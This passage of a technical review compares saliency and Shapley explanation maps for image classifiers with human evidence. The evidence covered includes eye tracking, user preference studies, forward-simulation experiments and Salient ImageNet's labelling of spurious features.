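In a second experiment, people saw the superpixels of a photograph one at a time and had to guess the object. The order came from either the workers' choices or a network's SHAP scores. According to Müller and colleagues' summary, people needed fewer superpixels with the networks' order. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may use more context than they realise. The workers' choices were therefore an imperfect guide even to what helps other people. The fact that the faces and hands help people does not prove that the networks used them, but it makes them harder to dismiss as noise.

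Müller and colleagues think the task may explain part of this. People asked to pick the most relevant pieces of a kimono photograph will probably start with the kimono, whatever they looked at when they recognised it. Eye tracking avoids this problem but has others, since people tend to look at the centre of a picture and at conspicuous details.

### Drawings, eye movements and computed maps

The Dresden study by Müller and colleagues compared both kinds of human evidence with two saliency methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, neither of which computes Shapley values. It used 60 photographs: 20 of objects (lighthouses and windmills), 20 of indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and 20 of landscapes (deserts and wheat fields).

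In an earlier experiment, 25 people classified these photographs while a camera tracked their eyes, and outlined the area they considered most relevant. The researchers combined the results into one map of eye movements and one map of outlines per photograph. They computed the Grad-CAM and XRAI maps for a ResNet-152. For each of the four maps, they kept the most important 5% of the photograph visible and blacked out the rest.

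New participants saw a label such as "desert", followed by one of these fragments, and had to decide quickly whether the two matched. Afterwards, 32 participants rated from 1 to 10 how well each fragment showed its class. The researchers also gave the fragments to the ResNet-152 and checked whether the right class was among its five most likely out of 365:

| Source of the visible 5% | Rating, objects | Rating, indoor scenes | Rating, landscapes | Network right, objects | Network right, landscapes |
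|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | 9.7 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 80% | 15% |
| Eye movements | 9.4 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 35% | 5% |
| Grad-CAM | 6.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 30% | 15% |
| XRAI | 8.6 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 50% | 0% |

The network recognised none of the indoor scenes from such small fragments.

People did almost equally well with the drawings and the eye movements, with similar reaction times. The network did much better with the drawings, although both sources mostly selected the same content. Müller and colleagues suspect that the shape of the fragments is responsible. Eye movements produce scattered blobs, and their sharp edges may confuse a network even though people can ignore them. If so, a network can fail on a partial image that contains the evidence it needs, which is also a problem for insertion and deletion tests. Müller and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which eye movements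 matched a network better than four saliency methods did. That experiment used gradual heat maps instead of cut-out blobs.

The network also recognised more objects from the drawings than from its own Grad-CAM and XRAI maps, so the maps may have missed some of the evidence the network uses. But the result comes from 20 photographs, one fragment size and a black baseline, and the gap between 80% and 50% is only six photographs.

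People's ratings would have been a poor guide to what the network can use in indoor scenes. People rated the XRAI fragments lowest for these scenes, but when the researchers enlarged the visible area to about a quarter of the photograph, the network did better with XRAI than with any other source. With more than 30% visible, its top five predictions included the right class for about 90% of the indoor scenes. People did not rate these larger fragments, so their ratings might have changed too.

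### Which Shapley maps people prefer

Two user studies include region-based Shapley maps. Rashid and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to rank four maps of the same photograph from most to least helpful for understanding the prediction. The students knew about machine learning but had no in-depth knowledge of explanation methods, and they did not know which method had produced which map. Each student ranked the maps of four photographs, showing a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench:

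| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Owen values, axis-aligned | 6% | 3.24 |

ShapBPT's lead over the axis-aligned method is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but its leads over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) are not significant at the usual 0.05 level. Rashid and colleagues call the study small and preliminary. It also used only four photographs, so it is hard to know how far the preference extends to other images.

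The students said afterwards that they preferred the ShapBPT maps because they were clear and crisp, with little noise. But the crisp borders come from the hierarchy, not from the scores. Adding a map with shuffled scores to the ranking would show whether the students responded to the borders or the scores. The students also saw only photographs that the network had classified correctly, where a map that marks the object is least likely to look wrong.

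Prabhakaran and colleagues tested MorphoSHAP with 43 participants and 150 ImageNet photographs, one from each of 150 classes. In the first task, participants saw one heat map and a masked photograph that showed only its most important part. They answered the question "What is this object?" by choosing one of four classes or "Not sure". The visible part was the most important shape for MorphoSHAP and the most important pixels, up to the same total area, for the other methods.

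In the second task, participants saw the complete photograph, its correct label and all four heat maps. They chose the one or two maps that gave "the clearest and most accurate explanation". These are the results, together with the average insertion scores on ImageNet from the same paper:

| Method | Object recognised | Chosen as best | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% | 0.685 |
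| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% | 0.876 |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% | 0.792 |
| Owen values, axis-aligned | 81.6% | not given | 0.847 |

The methods rank differently across the three columns. Participants recognised objects best from Grad-CAM's maps, but few chose those maps, which have the lowest insertion score. The axis-aligned maps have the second-highest insertion score, yet participants recognised the fewest objects from them, and the students in the ShapBPT study liked them least.

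Prabhakaran and colleagues call the first task forward simulation, which usually means predicting a model's output, but their participants had to name the object. If a network mistook a husky for a wolf, "husky" would still be the right answer, so the task measures how recognisable the visible part is to people. They conclude that MorphoSHAP significantly improves accuracy, but the statistical test shows only that some of the methods differ, and Grad-CAM's accuracy was higher than MorphoSHAP's. MorphoSHAP had the shortest median decision time, at 6.78 seconds, but the differences in time were not significant.

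The second task measures how convincing a map looks to someone who already knows the right answer. Participants were asked for maps that highlighted the relevant pixels accurately, but they had no information about which pixels the network used, so they could only compare the map with the object. The size of the preference is also uncertain, because the three percentages add up to 99.9% even though participants could choose two maps and the axis-aligned map was also an option.

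Experts who work with Shapley maps sometimes find them less convincing. *Machine-learning-enabled interpretation of tribological deformation patterns in large-scale MD data* (2025) applies SHAP's hierarchical method to images from simulations of materials under friction. For most samples, the maps highlighted features that made sense to the researchers, such as strongly deformed areas that counted against the class "elastic". In many cases, however, the influential regions did not fit the predicted class. This mismatch is the researchers' own impression, and any of the three causes that Müller and colleagues list could explain it.

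### Predicting what the classifier will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested whether saliency maps help people predict a classifier's output. They recruited 1,150 participants online. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. Participants then predicted the network's output for seven new images without maps.

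The test images have no highlights, so participants have to apply what they learned. This rules out tricks like the one Jacovi and Goldberg imagine, where the highlights themselves reveal whether an answer is correct.

Colin and colleagues calculate a method's usefulness as

$$\text{usefulness}=\frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied the maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who studied no maps}}$$

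and combine the results of the three sessions. A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference. A control group studied maps that highlight visually prominent parts of the image without using the classifier.

In the first of three tasks, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by backgrounds such as snow and grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts can hardly tell apart. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

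| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

None of these methods computes region-level Shapley values. The closest is occlusion.

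The husky task shows how asking people to predict a network's output can reveal an unfaithful map. The network was wrong on half of the images, so participants who assumed that it recognised the animal would predict its output correctly only about half the time. Those who realised that it used the background could do much better. In the last session, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps were right 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had seen no maps. A map that always marked the animal would have encouraged participants to assume that the network recognised it, however convincing the map looked.

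Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with faithfulness, measured by a deletion test. Methods with better deletion scores did not tend to be more useful, and some of the least useful had among the best scores. This is a reason to doubt deletion scores as a way of choosing a method. It is weaker evidence that faithfulness itself doesn't matter, because maps with scattered high scores can do well on deletion tests without being faithful. The comparison also includes only six methods for each task.

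No method helped people with the fox task. Colin and colleagues considered whether the maps were too complex, but found no difference in complexity between the tasks that would explain this. They favour the explanation that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the network relies on the ears of both kinds of fox, people can't tell from a highlighted ear whether its width, tip or colour matters. The finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike fits this explanation. Region-level Shapley maps have the same limitation.

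The same procedure would work for Shapley maps. One group could study Kernel SHAP maps on a fixed grid, and another could study the same maps with the scores shuffled among the squares. If the first group predicted the network's outputs better, the advantage would have to come from which squares had which scores.

### What people can add to a faithful map

Even a perfectly faithful map cannot show whether a classifier should use a region. A person has to decide whether a lawn is a legitimate clue that a dog is present. Some background may be useful, such as the surroundings of a traffic sign in traffic.

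In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked people to judge whether features were core or spurious, and used experiments to test which features a classifier uses. A feature is core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it often appears with the object but is not part of it, like the fingers in pictures of a "band aid".

To find candidate features, the researchers used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Single neurons near the output of such networks often respond to something people can recognise. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, the researchers selected the five neurons that contributed most to the class score on average. Five online workers judged each neuron using the five images of the predicted class that activated it most, heat maps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to activate it more strongly.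 The workers also saw a definition of the class, links and three example photographs.

The workers decided whether the neuron focused on the main object, a separate object or the background, gave their reasons, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A feature counted as spurious if most workers chose a separate object or the background. Of the 1,160 features, 160 counted as spurious, and these were spread over 93 classes.

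The heat maps show where one neuron is active, so they are not Shapley maps. Singla and Feizi used them to mark the same features in many more photographs, and a second group of workers confirmed that the maps still marked the same content for 95% of the features they checked. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes, with 4,370 core and 630 spurious features. Workers confirmed 96% of the core features but only 87% of the spurious ones, so the markings outside the object are somewhat less reliable. The labels also depend on fairly few people, since 137 workers judged the features of the 768 added classes, according to *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022).

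To test whether another classifier uses a spurious feature, which the workers' answers alone do not show, Singla and Feizi added noise to the marked regions and measured the loss of accuracy. For the class "drake", noise in any spurious region lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, compared with less than 5% for any core region, so an auditor who considered only the object would have missed the features that most affected accuracy.

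Human judgement can play the same role with Shapley maps. In the example of the 100 dog photographs, a person looking at the faithful maps would immediately notice the 20 highlighted lawns. They might also recognise features nobody had thought to outline, such as the photographer's source tag in the horse pictures.

Reviewing saliency maps by hand takes time, and *Explanation Alignment* warns that people who review only a few may miss important patterns or pick examples that suit them. Tools such as *Shared Interest* therefore calculate how well the maps agree with human annotations across a whole collection. An auditor can start with the photographs where agreement is lowest, replace the highlighted background, and check whether the class score changes. Some photographs with high agreement need checking too, because a map that highlights the object when the classifier didn't use it would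 put the photograph at the end of the list.
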